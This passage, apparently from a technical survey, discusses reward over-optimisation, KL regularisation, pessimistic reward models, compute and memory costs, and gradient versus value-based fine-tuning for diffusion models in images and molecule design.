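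We can see how temperature matters by adding a fourth output to the three-output example. The reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, taken from the output with reward 0. The fourth output's true reward is also 0, but the learned reward model gives it 4.

| Distribution | Share of the faulty output | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
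| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Tilted, α = 1 | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Tilted, α = 0.5 | 58.6% | 2.69 | 0.35 | 3.75 |
| Tilted, α = 0.25 | 99.6% | 3.99 | 0.01 | 6.87 |

At α = 0.5, the true reward has almost stopped improving, while the learned reward has risen more than fivefold. At α = 0.25, nearly every output is faulty. Sampling is exact in every row, so a better optimiser would not help.

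A small KL divergence limits this damage if the faulty outputs are rare under the reference model. Let p be their total probability under that model. A distribution D nats away can give them a probability of at most

(D + log 2) / log(1/p)

If a fault occurs once in a million samples from the reference model, a divergence of 1 nat limits it to about 12 per cent of the fine-tuned model's samples. At 70 nats, the calculated limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it gives no protection.

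Staying close to the reference model does not help with reward errors on outputs it often produces. If a docking program overrates large molecules and the reference model often produces them, steering can favour large molecules with very little increase in KL divergence. Passaro and colleagues also acknowledge that regularising towards the reference model preserves its biases along with its diversity.

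Pessimistic reward models address the error directly by lowering the predicted reward for outputs unlike those in the data. Uehara and colleagues recommend this approach when only a fixed dataset is available. One way is to train several reward models on random resamples of the data and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions from the mean. Suppose the predictions for the faulty output have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the models' predictions are identical for each of the other three. Subtracting two standard deviations reduces the faulty output's score to 0. At α = 0.25, its share falls from 99.6 per cent to about 0.003 per cent.

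This correction works with both methods because the adjusted reward is still a number. It fails if all the models make the same mistake, which is likely when their data has the same gaps. Too much pessimism also rules out new outputs that really are better.

When a laboratory can test new outputs, Uehara and colleagues add a bonus for uncertain outputs instead of a penalty. They describe a cycle of generating candidates, measuring them, retraining the reward model and fine-tuning again. If the reward model overestimates an output, the new measurement corrects the error, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

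Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure not used in the steering. For a protein, this could be a laboratory test or a reward model trained on separate data, and Su and colleagues use a held-out test of this kind. In Singhal and colleagues' image experiments, adding gradients of ImageReward, the steering reward, raised the ImageReward score considerably but the separate GenEval score only slightly. The two scales differ, so this does not prove over-optimisation, but the ImageReward score alone would have made the gradients look much more helpful.

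A second reward model may still miss a loss of variety. Passaro and colleagues note that preference models such as ImageReward score each image in isolation, so they cannot detect a model that produces nearly the same image every time. Passaro and colleagues therefore also generated 64 images per prompt and compared them with each other and with 64 images from the reference model.

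## How much memory and computation does each method need?

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood does most of its computation before producing the first useful output, while value-weighted sampling repeats its computation for every output. Which method needs less computation overall therefore depends on how many outputs the user wants and how long the reward takes to evaluate.

### What to count

We measure computation mainly in denoiser passes. One denoiser pass runs the network once on one noisy state. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so one training pass takes about as long as three denoiser passes. We count reward calls separately because some rewards take far longer to compute than a denoiser pass.

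Memory use depends mainly on activations, the intermediate results of the network's layers. Ordinary generation can discard each layer's activations once the next layers have used them. A backward pass needs them again, so the program must store or recompute them.

Generating one output without steering takes T passes through the network. Many image models use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt by running the network both with and without the prompt. The counts below exclude this guidance, which doubles the number of passes.

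### Backpropagating through the whole chain

Reward backpropagation runs T forward passes and then T backward passes, which for T = 50 takes as much computation as 150 forward passes. It also has to store the activations of all 50 network calls and of the reward model until the backward passes reach them. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes video models, reports a peak of 56 GB when backpropagating through only the last denoising step and 75 GB for the last four, or about 6 GB per extra step. At that rate, 50 steps would take about 370 GB, while an H100, a widely used processor for AI training, has 80 GB.

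Checkpointing reduces this memory by recomputing activations. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) store only the input to each denoising step. When the backward pass reaches a step, the program reruns the network on the stored input, uses the new activations and discards them. *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024) uses the same technique when removing unneeded parts of a diffusion model, and describes the memory as independent of T. The T stored inputs still take up space, but *DITTO* (2024), which steers a music model, notes that they are tiny compared with the activations. The recomputation adds T forward passes, which raises the total from 150 to 200 passes for T = 50.

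Truncation saves both memory and computation by backpropagating through only the last K steps. With K = 1, the computation falls to 52 passes and the program stores the activations of only one network call. The earlier steps then contribute nothing to the gradient. *Reward Score Matching* describes this as giving up the consistency of the full gradient to save memory. In practice, truncation can do little harm or even improve results. *Diffusion-DRF*'s overall score rose from 53.16 with K = 1 to 55.38 with K = 4, but the last extra step added only 0.33, close to the variation between runs. Clark and colleagues found that gradients through the full chain can grow uncontrollably, and that truncated versions learned more from the same number of updates.

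Truncated training still spends most of its time generating images, so Clark and colleagues also reuse each image. They add fresh noise to a finished image, denoise it in one step and backpropagate the reward of the result. Doing this twice per image raises the count from 52 to 58 passes, in line with their estimate of about 10 per cent more computation. It made training about twice as efficient.

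Low-rank adapters reduce the memory used for gradients and optimiser data, which are needed only for the weights being trained. They freeze each weight matrix W and train a small correction BA, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million numbers. With the rank of 16 that *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) uses, A and B together contain about 41,000. But the reward gradient must still pass through the frozen layers, so adapters alone do not stop activation memory from growing with T.

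Adjoint methods calculate how the reward depends on each intermediate state. They start from the reward gradient at the finished output and work back towards the noise:

λ_0 = ∇r(x_0), λ_t = (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t)ᵀ · λ_{t−1}

Here λ_t lists how fast the final reward changes with each number in x_t. A backward pass computes the product on the right without building the large matrix of derivatives. The program handles one step at a time, so it never has to store the activations of the whole chain at once. Step-by-step checkpointing carries out the same recursion. Adjoint matching also turns each λ_t into a regression target, so the program can train the network on individual steps. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) points out that checkpointing, adjoint methods and reversible networks all save memory but require extra computation. It proposes a shortcut that differentiates through only one step of the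 chain.

### Training on one step at a time

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood doesn't need to keep the activations for every denoising step in memory at once, because its loss is a sum over separate steps. The program can compute the gradient for one step, add it to a running total and discard the activations before moving to the next.

A policy gradient is a sum of per-step gradients multiplied by one number for the whole path, so it can be computed a few steps at a time. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024) does this for a related loss whose gradient has the same form. Memory use then stays fixed as the number of steps T grows, while training time grows in proportion to T. The paper's text-to-image experiments instead computed gradients for a random 8 of the 50 steps, which saves computation but makes the updates noisier.

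The algorithm in Uehara and colleagues' 2024 tutorial saves memory in this way but generates far more outputs than necessary, because it needs a separate batch of m outputs for every step index t. With T = 50 and m = 64, a single update requires 3,200 complete outputs, 160,000 denoiser passes and 3,200 reward calls. Sharing the first part of each path among all values of t would only halve the denoiser passes and would not reduce the reward calls, because the reference model must still complete a separate output for each t.

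Choosing one random t for each output removes this factor of 50. An update then takes 64 outputs, 3,200 passes for generation and 64 reward calls. Its gradient points in the same direction on average but is noisier, because it uses fewer samples. Another option is to generate whole paths with the reference model and train on every step of each path. This gives 50 training examples per reward call, but the paths no longer cover the states the current model tends to reach.

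The version that weights finished outputs does not need the paths, and it can train at one noise level per output or at several. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice for policy gradients that estimate likelihood from the denoising loss. Training at one random noise level per output worked about as well as training at all of them.

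The table compares the computation and memory needed for training when T = 50. The second column gives all denoiser computation as an equivalent number of ordinary passes, and the last gives the number of network calls whose activations must be in memory at once.

| Method | Denoiser cost per sample | Reward calls per sample | Calls with stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward backpropagation, full chain | 150 | 1, with gradient | 50 |
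| The same with checkpointing | 200 | 1, with gradient | 1 |
| Reward backpropagation, last step only | 52 | 1, with gradient | 1 |
| Policy gradient, all steps | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted, all steps of each path | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted, one step per output | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted, tutorial's algorithm | 2,650 | 50 | 1 |

For the tutorial's algorithm, "per sample" means per unit of batch size m. A penalty that compares the current model with the reference model adds about one pass for each step trained.

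### Steering each output

At every step, SVDD with the posterior-mean approximation needs about M denoiser passes and M reward calls, where M is the number of candidates. Drawing the candidates takes no extra passes because they all come from the same Gaussian, but estimating the finished output from each one takes a pass. The selected candidate's pass also gives the mean of the next denoising step, which saves a pass there. With T = 50 steps and M = 10, the exact total is 491 passes and 500 reward calls, compared with 50 passes for an unsteered output.

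With a learned value function, SVDD needs only 50 denoiser passes per output, plus 500 runs of the value network, which may be much smaller than the denoiser. It makes no reward calls during generation, but training the value network requires generating and scoring a set of outputs beforehand.

None of these versions stores activations for a backward pass. Li and colleagues note that the program can evaluate the M candidates one after another, which takes about M times as long, or in parallel, which takes about M times the memory. They describe sequential evaluation in their text and report that measured time grows linearly with M while memory stays nearly constant. In a figure caption, they report the reverse, which parallel evaluation would produce.

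Other samplers use far fewer reward calls for similar numbers of passes. With ten candidates, best-of-N takes 500 passes and 10 reward calls. *CoDe* with blocks of five steps takes about 500 passes and 100 calls. Feynman-Kac steering with four particles, 100 steps and five rounds of resampling takes 400 passes and about 20 calls.

These differences matter for slow rewards. Suppose a docking run takes as long as 1,000 denoiser passes. SVDD's 500 docking calls then take as long as 500,000 passes, and the denoiser's share of the computation is negligible. Best-of-N could generate and dock 500 complete molecules with about 5 per cent more computation, so a fair comparison with SVDD would use N = 500 rather than N = 10.

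### When training pays for itself

A training run of 1,000 updates with 64 samples each generates 64,000 samples, which takes 3.2 million passes. Training on all 50 steps of each sample takes 3.2 million training passes, which use as much computation as 9.6 million ordinary passes. The total is equivalent to 12.8 million ordinary passes.

The fine-tuned model then generates each output in 50 passes, while SVDD takes about 500. Fine-tuning therefore saves 450 passes per output and needs less total computation than SVDD after 12.8 million / 450, or about 28,000 outputs. Training on one random step per sample reduces the training total to 3.4 million passes and the threshold to about 7,500 outputs. With the tutorial's algorithm as written, the threshold would be about 377,000 outputs.

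Reward calls change the result because SVDD makes 500 of them for every output, while training makes 64,000 in total and the fine-tuned model needs none. If one reward call costs as much as c denoiser passes, the break-even number of outputs is

(12,800,000 + 64,000 · c) / (450 + 500 · c)

The table gives the results for different values of c. The tutorial's algorithm makes 3.2 million reward calls instead of 64,000.

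| Cost of a reward call, in denoiser passes | All steps of each path | One step per output | Tutorial's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28,444 | 7,538 | 376,889 |
| 1 | 13,541 | 3,638 | 181,895 |
| 10 | 2,466 | 740 | 36,991 |
| 100 | 381 | 194 | 9,705 |
| 1,000 | 153 | 135 | 6,733 |

For very slow rewards, the break-even points in the first two columns approach 64,000 / 500, or 128 outputs. A chemist who wants 200 candidate molecules and uses a slow docking program as the reward would therefore use less computation by training than by sampling with SVDD, even though training makes 64,000 docking calls. The break-even point is this low because SVDD makes 500 reward calls per output. It rises to 640 outputs when training is compared with *CoDe*, which makes 100 calls per output, and to 6,400 when compared with best-of-10.

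The calculation assumes that both methods produce equally good outputs and that a single training run of 1,000 updates is enough. If finding a good temperature takes five runs, the break-even point is five times as high. Switching to another protein also means training again, whereas posterior-mean SVDD only needs the new docking program.

Value-weighted sampling can also finish sooner than training when many reward calls run in parallel. Suppose each call takes one minute and there are enough processors to run all the calls in a batch at once. SVDD needs 50 rounds of calls, or 50 minutes, however many outputs it generates in parallel. The training run needs 1,000 rounds, or nearly 17 hours, because each update must finish before the next batch of samples starts.

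### Measured training times

Measured times can differ considerably from those the counts imply, because the counts ignore overheads and treat every method's network calls as equally efficient. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, timed five methods, all of which use reward gradients, on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each update used 64 images and four training targets per image, on four GH200 processors. The last column is the time per update multiplied by their 300 updates and four processors.

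| Method | Sampling steps | Seconds per update | GPU hours for 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple endpoint reward fine-tuning (SERF) | 5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| SERF | 10 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Reward score matching | 10 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| DRaFT with noised copies | 10 | 32.6 | 10.9 |
| Adjoint matching | 10 | 73.3 | 24.4 |
| Adjoint matching | 40 | 181.9 | 60.6 |
| VGG-Flow | 10 | 127.1 | 42.4 |

SERF computes the reward gradient once for each finished image, adds noise to the image several times and trains the network at each noisy state. It works much like reward-weighted training on finished outputs, except that it uses the reward gradient to shift the target velocity instead of using the reward to weight the loss. DRaFT also trains on noised copies but evaluates the reward again for each one, which is probably much of the reason it takes longer. Adjoint matching has to carry the gradient back through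 the sampling chain. VGG-Flow trains a second network to correct its estimate of the gradient.

Reusing finished images takes little computation. An update with 88 images and one noisy copy of each took 9.5 seconds, while an update with 48 images and eight noisy copies of each took 9.0 seconds and provided more than four times as many training targets. These timings imply that generating and scoring an image took about nine times as long as training on one noisy copy of it. Reuse would be even more worthwhile with a slower black-box reward, but more copies cannot replace a varied set of images.

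Choi and colleagues trained the same image model without reward gradients, using a policy-gradient method with GenEval as the reward. The model reached a score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours on H100s. They report that their method is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, an earlier policy-gradient method, and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which implies roughly 410 and 180 GPU hours for those methods.

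Choi and colleagues' method is faster than Flow-GRPO mostly because its sampling takes less computation. Flow-GRPO needs a noisy sampler because it calculates the probability of each denoising step, and it stores the whole path. Choi and colleagues estimate the likelihood from finished images, so they can use a deterministic sampler with 10 steps instead of about 40. When they kept the noisy sampler, their method was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. They also halved the number of model passes for each image by training without classifier-free guidance. Reward-weighted training on finished outputs can reduce computation in the same ways.

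The 90 hours and SERF's 3 hours are for different rewards, stopping points and processors, so they can't be used to compare training with and without gradients.

### The tutorial's comparison table

Uehara and colleagues summarise the methods in a table, given here with "yes" in place of each tick. Path consistency learning, in the last row, trains the denoiser and a value function together so that they agree along each path.

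| Method | Memory efficiency | Computational efficiency | Without learning value functions | Distribution-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | | yes | |
| Reward backpropagation | | yes | yes | |
| Reward-weighted maximum likelihood | yes | | yes | yes |
| Value-weighted sampling | yes | | | yes |
| Path consistency learning | yes | | | yes |

The memory column agrees with the counts for the basic versions. PPO, reward-weighted training and path consistency learning can all process a few steps at a time, and value-weighted sampling does not train the denoiser. Reward backpropagation lacks a tick because it stores activations for the whole chain. With checkpointing or truncation, its activation memory falls to about one network call, so it could have a tick too. Uehara and colleagues suggest truncation, adjoint methods and gradient accumulation as remedies. Gradient accumulation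 processes a large batch in smaller parts, but each sample still needs the memory for its own chain.

Full backpropagation takes 150 to 200 passes per sample, and a policy gradient or reward-weighted training on all steps takes 200. The versions of backpropagation and reward-weighted training that need the least computation are almost equal, at 52 and 53 passes. Backpropagation's tick in the computation column is therefore justified only if reward gradients reduce the number of samples needed, which the next section examines. With a black-box reward, backpropagation also needs extra computation to train a differentiable approximation of the reward. Omitting the tick for value-weighted sampling is right for someone who wants 100,000 outputs with a fast reward, but wrong for someone who wants 100.

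The third column's title is misleading. According to the table's caption, a tick means that a method can use a black-box reward directly, without training a differentiable reward function. By that definition, reward backpropagation should not have a tick, since the tutorial's own algorithm for it starts by training such a function when the reward has no gradient. The tick is correct only in the literal sense that backpropagation needs no value function. The blank for value-weighted sampling applies to the gradient form, the only one the tutorial's algorithm covers. Posterior-mean SVDD, which appeared later, uses the black-box reward without any training, but calls it 500 times per output.

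## When can reward values do the work of reward gradients?

Training often needs fewer samples with reward gradients than with reward values, because a gradient gives one number for each coordinate of the output, while a value is a single number. But values can guide learning even when the reward has no useful gradient, and they are sometimes more reliable than gradients.

### How random sampling smooths a step

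Suppose a model samples a number x from a normal distribution with mean μ = −1 and variance 1. The reward is 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and training can change only μ. The reward is flat on both sides of the step, so its gradient is 0 at every sample and backpropagating through the reward never moves μ. However, the expected reward is the probability that x is above 0, which is 0.159 at μ = −1 and rises smoothly as μ increases. Its slope at μ = −1 is 0.242, the height of the bell curve at 0.

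Backpropagation gets the wrong answer because it differentiates the reward first and averages afterwards. The order makes no difference for a smooth reward, but it does when the reward jumps. The policy-gradient identity from the first section avoids the problem by differentiating the sampling distribution instead of the reward. For a Gaussian with variance σ², it becomes

slope = E[ r(x) · (x − μ) ] / σ²

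A sample at x = 0.5 contributes 1 × 1.5, and a sample below 0 contributes nothing. The contributions average 0.242 with a standard deviation of 0.585, so estimating the slope with a standard error of 10 per cent takes (0.585/0.0242)², or about 580 samples. Researchers call this a zeroth-order estimate because it uses only the reward's values, while a first-order estimate uses the reward's first derivatives.

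*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same step function to explain errors in physics simulators. It also considers the common remedy of replacing the step with a steep ramp. The ramp's gradient has almost the right average, but only samples that land on the ramp contribute to it. The table compares the estimates for ramps centred at 0.

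| Estimate | Average | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the step | 0 | No number is enough |
| Gradient of a ramp of width 0.01 | 0.242 | 41,000 |
| Gradient of a ramp of width 0.6 | 0.242 | 590 |
| Gradient of a ramp of width 2 | 0.239 | 110 |
| Reward values | 0.242 | 580 |
| Reward values minus their mean | 0.242 | 410 |

With the narrowest ramp, there is a 78 per cent chance that no sample in a batch of 100 lands on the ramp. The estimated slope is then 0 for every sample, so the estimate appears to have no variance. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The usual way of combining two estimates fails here because it gives more weight to the one that varies less.

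Reward-weighted maximum likelihood weights each sample by exp(r/α) instead of the plain reward. At α = 0.5, the weighted average of the samples is −0.23, so one exact fit moves μ from −1 to that value. This raises the probability of success from 16 to 41 per cent, even though the reward's gradient is zero everywhere.

Reward values become less sample-efficient as the output grows. Suppose the model produces 1,000 numbers and only the first affects the reward. The gradient of a ramp is zero in the other 999 directions, so using the gradient takes no more samples than before. The zeroth-order estimate multiplies all 1,000 displacements by the same reward, which adds noise in every irrelevant direction. Keeping its total error to 10 per cent of the slope now takes about 271,000 samples instead of 580.

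Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the zeroth-order estimate that is proportional to the number of steps times the number of coordinates per state. An image model has 50 steps and many thousands of coordinates, so the bound is very large. In practice, the variance depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions in which an update can move the model independently. This can be much smaller than the number of steps times coordinates, because the same network weights control every step and every part of the image.

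### The price of exponential weights

Exponential weights also reduce the information in a batch. The effective sample size, introduced above for sequential Monte Carlo, measures this loss. In the three-output example at α = 0.5, it is 12.5 per cent of the number of samples drawn, so 1,000 weighted samples are about as informative as 125 samples from the tilted distribution.

| Temperature | KL from reference, in nats | exp(KL) | Effective sample size | Samples drawn per effective sample |
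|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 12.5% | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.67 | 39 | 1.4% | 70 |

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that estimating an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another takes roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. The error is small with many times more samples than this, but with many times fewer, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong because the samples miss most of the outputs that matter. The threshold is sharp if the logarithm of the weight varies little across the target's outputs. Otherwise, the transition spans a factor of about exp(s) in sample size, where s is the typical size of that variation.

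The last column of the table gives a more pessimistic count, based on the variance of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds this count and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The following example adapts one from Chatterjee and Diaconis to sequence design. Suppose a reference model produces 100 independent letters, each good with probability 0.5, and the reward is the number of good letters. Tilting at α = 1.18 raises the probability to 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, while the variance-based count is 2.8 million. Here s is about 3.9, which spreads the threshold of 3,700 over a factor of about 50 in each direction. For 200 letters, the KL divergence doubles and exp(KL) rises to 14 million.

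Weighting finished outputs in a single step is therefore impractical for long sequences unless the target is close to the reference model. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, or approaching the target through intermediate distributions. With 100 letters, ten rounds at ten times the temperature reach the same target, and each round keeps an effective sample size of at least 83 per cent. However, the network must fit each intermediate distribution well, because errors carry over to the next round. Sequential Monte Carlo similarly divides the change into steps within a single generation, and its success depends on informative value estimates.

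Uehara and colleagues' algorithm rolls in with the current model, which also helps because the completions start from states that the improved model has already reached. In the two-step version of the three-output example, completions from state B have an effective sample size of 25 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for complete runs of the reference model.

Rare successes are the hardest case. If training keeps only outputs above a reward threshold and a fraction p of reference samples pass, the target's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p), so exp(KL) is 1/p. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) refines Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold into an exact condition. For plain sampling, the condition is that n · p, the expected number of successes among n samples, grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A standard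 error of 10 per cent takes about 100 successes. If one molecule in 100,000 binds well enough, getting 100 successes requires generating and docking about 10 million molecules.

A batch can also hide a low effective sample size, because the calculated figure looks highest when the most important samples are missing. In the three-output example, a batch of 91 outputs with reward 0 and nine with reward 1 misses the best output. Its calculated effective sample size is 43 per cent of the batch, while the true long-run figure is 12.5 per cent. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that using the estimated variance to decide when to stop sampling has a similar flaw.

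They propose instead comparing the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, with a threshold such as 1 per cent. The largest share is 4.7 per cent in the batch without the best output and about 26 per cent in the batch with one copy of it, so the test correctly rejects both. Passing the test takes about 2,600 samples. It can still wrongly accept a batch if a single very rare output has an enormous weight, because ordinary batches never contain that output.

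### Where each estimate works during generation

The balance between reward values and reward gradients changes during generation. *Reward Score Matching* analyses this change by writing many fine-tuning methods as one regression problem. The network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data and equals the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − s_t). The regression target is the reference model's score plus an estimate of ∇v_t/α, the value function's gradient divided by the temperature.

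*Reward Score Matching* classifies the methods by how they estimate that slope. Suppose the program draws K next states from the same x_t, using fresh noise z₁ to z_K, and continues each one towards a finished output. The two estimates of the average slope at x_{t−1} are

first-order: (1/K) · Σ ∇r(x̂_0)

zeroth-order: (1/(K · σ_t)) · Σ r(x̂_0) · z

The gradient in the first formula is with respect to x_{t−1}, and x̂_0 is either the finished output or an estimate of it. The second formula is the one from the step example, with μ replaced by the mean of the denoising step.

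Most practical first-order methods differentiate the reward of the posterior mean. This takes little computation and has low variance, but it is biased at high noise levels, where the posterior mean poorly represents the final samples. Differentiating through every remaining step removes this bias for smooth rewards but requires much more memory or recomputation. The zeroth-order estimate avoids the bias by running each continuation to the end and scoring the result.

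The estimate's weakness is its variance, which is largest late in generation. If the rewards are scaled to have variance 1, each coordinate of the estimate has a variance of about 1/(K · σ_t²). With K = 6 continuations, this is 0.67 at σ_t = 0.5 and 16.7 at σ_t = 0.1, so the later step would need 25 times as many continuations to match the earlier precision. The variance grows because a small amount of fresh noise hardly changes the output, and so accounts for little of the difference between two rewards.

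Many first-order methods reduce the influence of the noisiest steps because their bias is largest there, and improved zeroth-order methods do the same for the last steps because that is where their variance is largest.

The zeroth-order estimate is unbiased for the slope of the average reward, but not for the slope of the soft value. In the step example at α = 0.5, these slopes are 0.242 and 0.384, respectively. *Reward Score Matching* acknowledges the difference and explains that most implementations use plain rewards and add the KL penalty separately. A version that fully matched the soft value would subtract the remaining KL penalties from each reward before multiplying by z. In reward-weighted maximum likelihood, the exponentially weighted average of z, multiplied by α/σ_t, estimates the soft value's slope directly.

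### The two-dimensional test

*Reward Score Matching* measures the errors on a problem with a known answer. The reference distribution is an equal mixture of three bell curves in two dimensions, and the reward is half the first coordinate plus 3. The tilted distribution is then another mixture of bell curves, so the slope of the value function can be computed exactly at every noise level. The test compares estimates by root-mean-square error for equal amounts of computation.

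At a high noise level, first-order estimates with only one step of lookahead were severely biased. Zeroth-order estimates from complete runs were not, but they needed many more samples. Subtracting the mean reward reduced the zeroth-order error without extra computation. When both kinds of estimate used the same lookahead, the first-order error usually fell faster as the number of samples increased.

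With few samples, a more biased estimate was sometimes more accurate. Stopping early and scoring the posterior mean could beat scoring finished outputs, especially for zeroth-order estimates, because the posterior mean averages out the randomness of the remaining steps. A program with a black-box reward can therefore accept some bias to get less noisy estimates. Adding noise at only a few selected steps also improved the estimates, but partly because it replaced the problem with an easier one.

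Because the reward in this test is linear, the reward at the posterior mean equals the average reward, so the test leaves out the error that makes the posterior mean fail for x². The measured bias must come from something else, probably the difference between the average reward and the soft value. The test is also only two-dimensional, which makes the zeroth-order estimate look far better than it would for an image.

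### Redesigning full training runs

The same analysis suggested changes to existing training methods. TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow models, originally tries six continuations, or branches, from the intermediate state at every step. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an aesthetic score as the reward, *Reward Score Matching* instead used four branches at the first step and ten at the second-to-last, in line with the growing variance. It used none at the last step, which remained too noisy to be useful. It also made the limit on update size comparable across steps. With these changes, the reward rose faster, and the trade-off between reward and KL divergence stayed similar.

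For GenEval, the best allocation was the opposite because the overall composition forms early. The redesign used 6, 6, 8 and 10 branches at the first four steps and none afterwards. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, matching the published result for TempFlow-GRPO with an estimated fifth of the training compute.

The fivefold saving is only an estimate because *Reward Score Matching* did not rerun the baseline. It took the baseline's learning curve from a published figure and estimated the training time from the duration of each step. Without a rerun, it also could not compare KL divergence at equal scores. The timings exclude the time spent computing GenEval rewards, so the saving may not hold when a slow docking program computes the reward.

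Other measures of the GenEval model gave mixed results. It scored higher than TempFlow-GRPO on counting (0.98 vs. 0.96) but lower on matching attributes to objects (0.87 vs. 0.91). Relative to the original image model, its CLIP score rose from 0.289 to 0.316, but its score on PickScore, a model of human preferences, fell from 22.67 to 22.28. The fall is small, but it suggests that some of the improvement in GenEval made the images less visually appealing.

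A third experiment used PCPO, another policy-gradient method, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences. PCPO draws one continuation at each of 50 steps. Drawing four continuations at every tenth step, which produces fewer but more reliable estimates, gave a higher reward at the same KL divergence with roughly the same computation per round.

*Reward Score Matching* also redesigned two first-order methods, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, again with HPSv2.1. It replaced the gradient at the posterior mean with the gradient at the finished image and gave more weight to noisy steps. The reward rose much faster for both methods. Changing the weights alone helped much less, so the better gradient was essential. The new gradient is still approximate because it ignores how changes in a noisy state affect the finished image.

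These experiments show that both kinds of method had room for improvement. They don't show that values and gradients are equally efficient, because none of them compares the two with the same model, reward, prompts and computation. The framework also does not exactly cover reward-weighted regression on finished outputs, which weights the pre-training loss instead of adding an estimated slope to the reference score. For this reason, *Reward Score Matching* treats DiffusionNFT as a close relative, and it suggests that the difference may explain DiffusionNFT's weaker stability. The variance analysis applies more directly to the step-by-step version of reward-weighted maximum likelihood, whose training signal is the same product of weight and fresh noise.

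### When gradients mislead

A gradient can be exact for each sample and still lead training in the wrong direction. In one of Suh and colleagues' simulations, the goal is to throw a ball at a pivoting bar to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best throws are close to the point where the ball misses the bar. Gradients from successful throws pushed the aim past this point, and the optimiser could not recover. The zeroth-order method settled on a safe throw because it used reward values, which included the low rewards from misses.

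Gradients can also become too variable without any jump. When Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another over 200 time steps, first-order estimates worked better with a soft contact spring, and zeroth-order estimates worked better with a spring 100 times stiffer. In a chaotic double pendulum, tiny changes grow over time, and the variance of the first-order estimate eventually exceeded that of the zeroth-order estimate. A long denoising chain can have a similar problem. Clark and colleagues found that gradients through the full chain grew uncontrollably.

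Later work suggests that such failures are less common than these examples imply. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original problems but found little sign of empirical bias on standard robotics tasks. On those tasks, it was enough to combine the two estimates at each time step, giving more weight to the less variable one.

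They also provide a test for detecting jumps. If a reward is smooth, large variations in its value must come with a large average gradient or large variations in the gradient. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the test requires

variance of gradient ≥ 1.4 · (variance of reward)/σ² − 2 · ‖average gradient‖²

The factor of 1.4, their default, allows for some departure from a quadratic function. For the step reward, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.19, so the test rejects the gradient. For the ramp of width 2, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is slightly negative, so the gradient passes. If the gradient fails, the program uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

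For docking scores and laboratory measurements, the gradient usually comes from a surrogate, a differentiable model trained to predict the reward. Suppose x measures a molecule's size, and the reward is 1 only between 0 and 1, where the molecule fills the pocket but still fits. A surrogate trained only on molecules smaller than 0.5 might learn that everything above 0 earns a reward of 1. When the generative model's mean size reaches 1, the true slope of the expected reward is −0.157, but the surrogate's is +0.242, so training on the surrogate keeps making the molecules larger. Drawing more samples from the generative model cannot correct this unless they are scored with the real reward. An estimate of the slope from real reward values has the right sign on average.

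### Conditions for parity

Fine-tuning with reward values matches fine-tuning with reward gradients if it reaches the same reward at the same KL divergence using the same total resources. Whether this is likely depends on four properties of the problem, which a designer can check before a long training run.

Reward calls must be fast. The training run in the previous section made 64,000 calls, which take about a minute of processor time at one millisecond each but 44 days at one minute each. If 5,000 scored examples are enough to train an accurate surrogate, using the surrogate's gradient reduces the number of real reward calls almost thirteenfold.

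High-reward outputs must not be too rare. The designer can check for this problem early by scoring several batches of reference samples and calculating the largest weight's share of the total. If the share stays well above 1 per cent at the intended temperature, the designer can raise the temperature, divide training into several rounds or resample during generation. If every sample gets the minimum score, reweighting cannot favour any of them, and a gradient does not help either if the reward is flat.

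The effective dimension must be low enough for the updates to be consistent. The program can check this by comparing the directions of updates from two independent batches. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if each update is mostly noise. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, two batches of 580 samples give a similarity of about 0.18. With a single coordinate, it is almost always 1.

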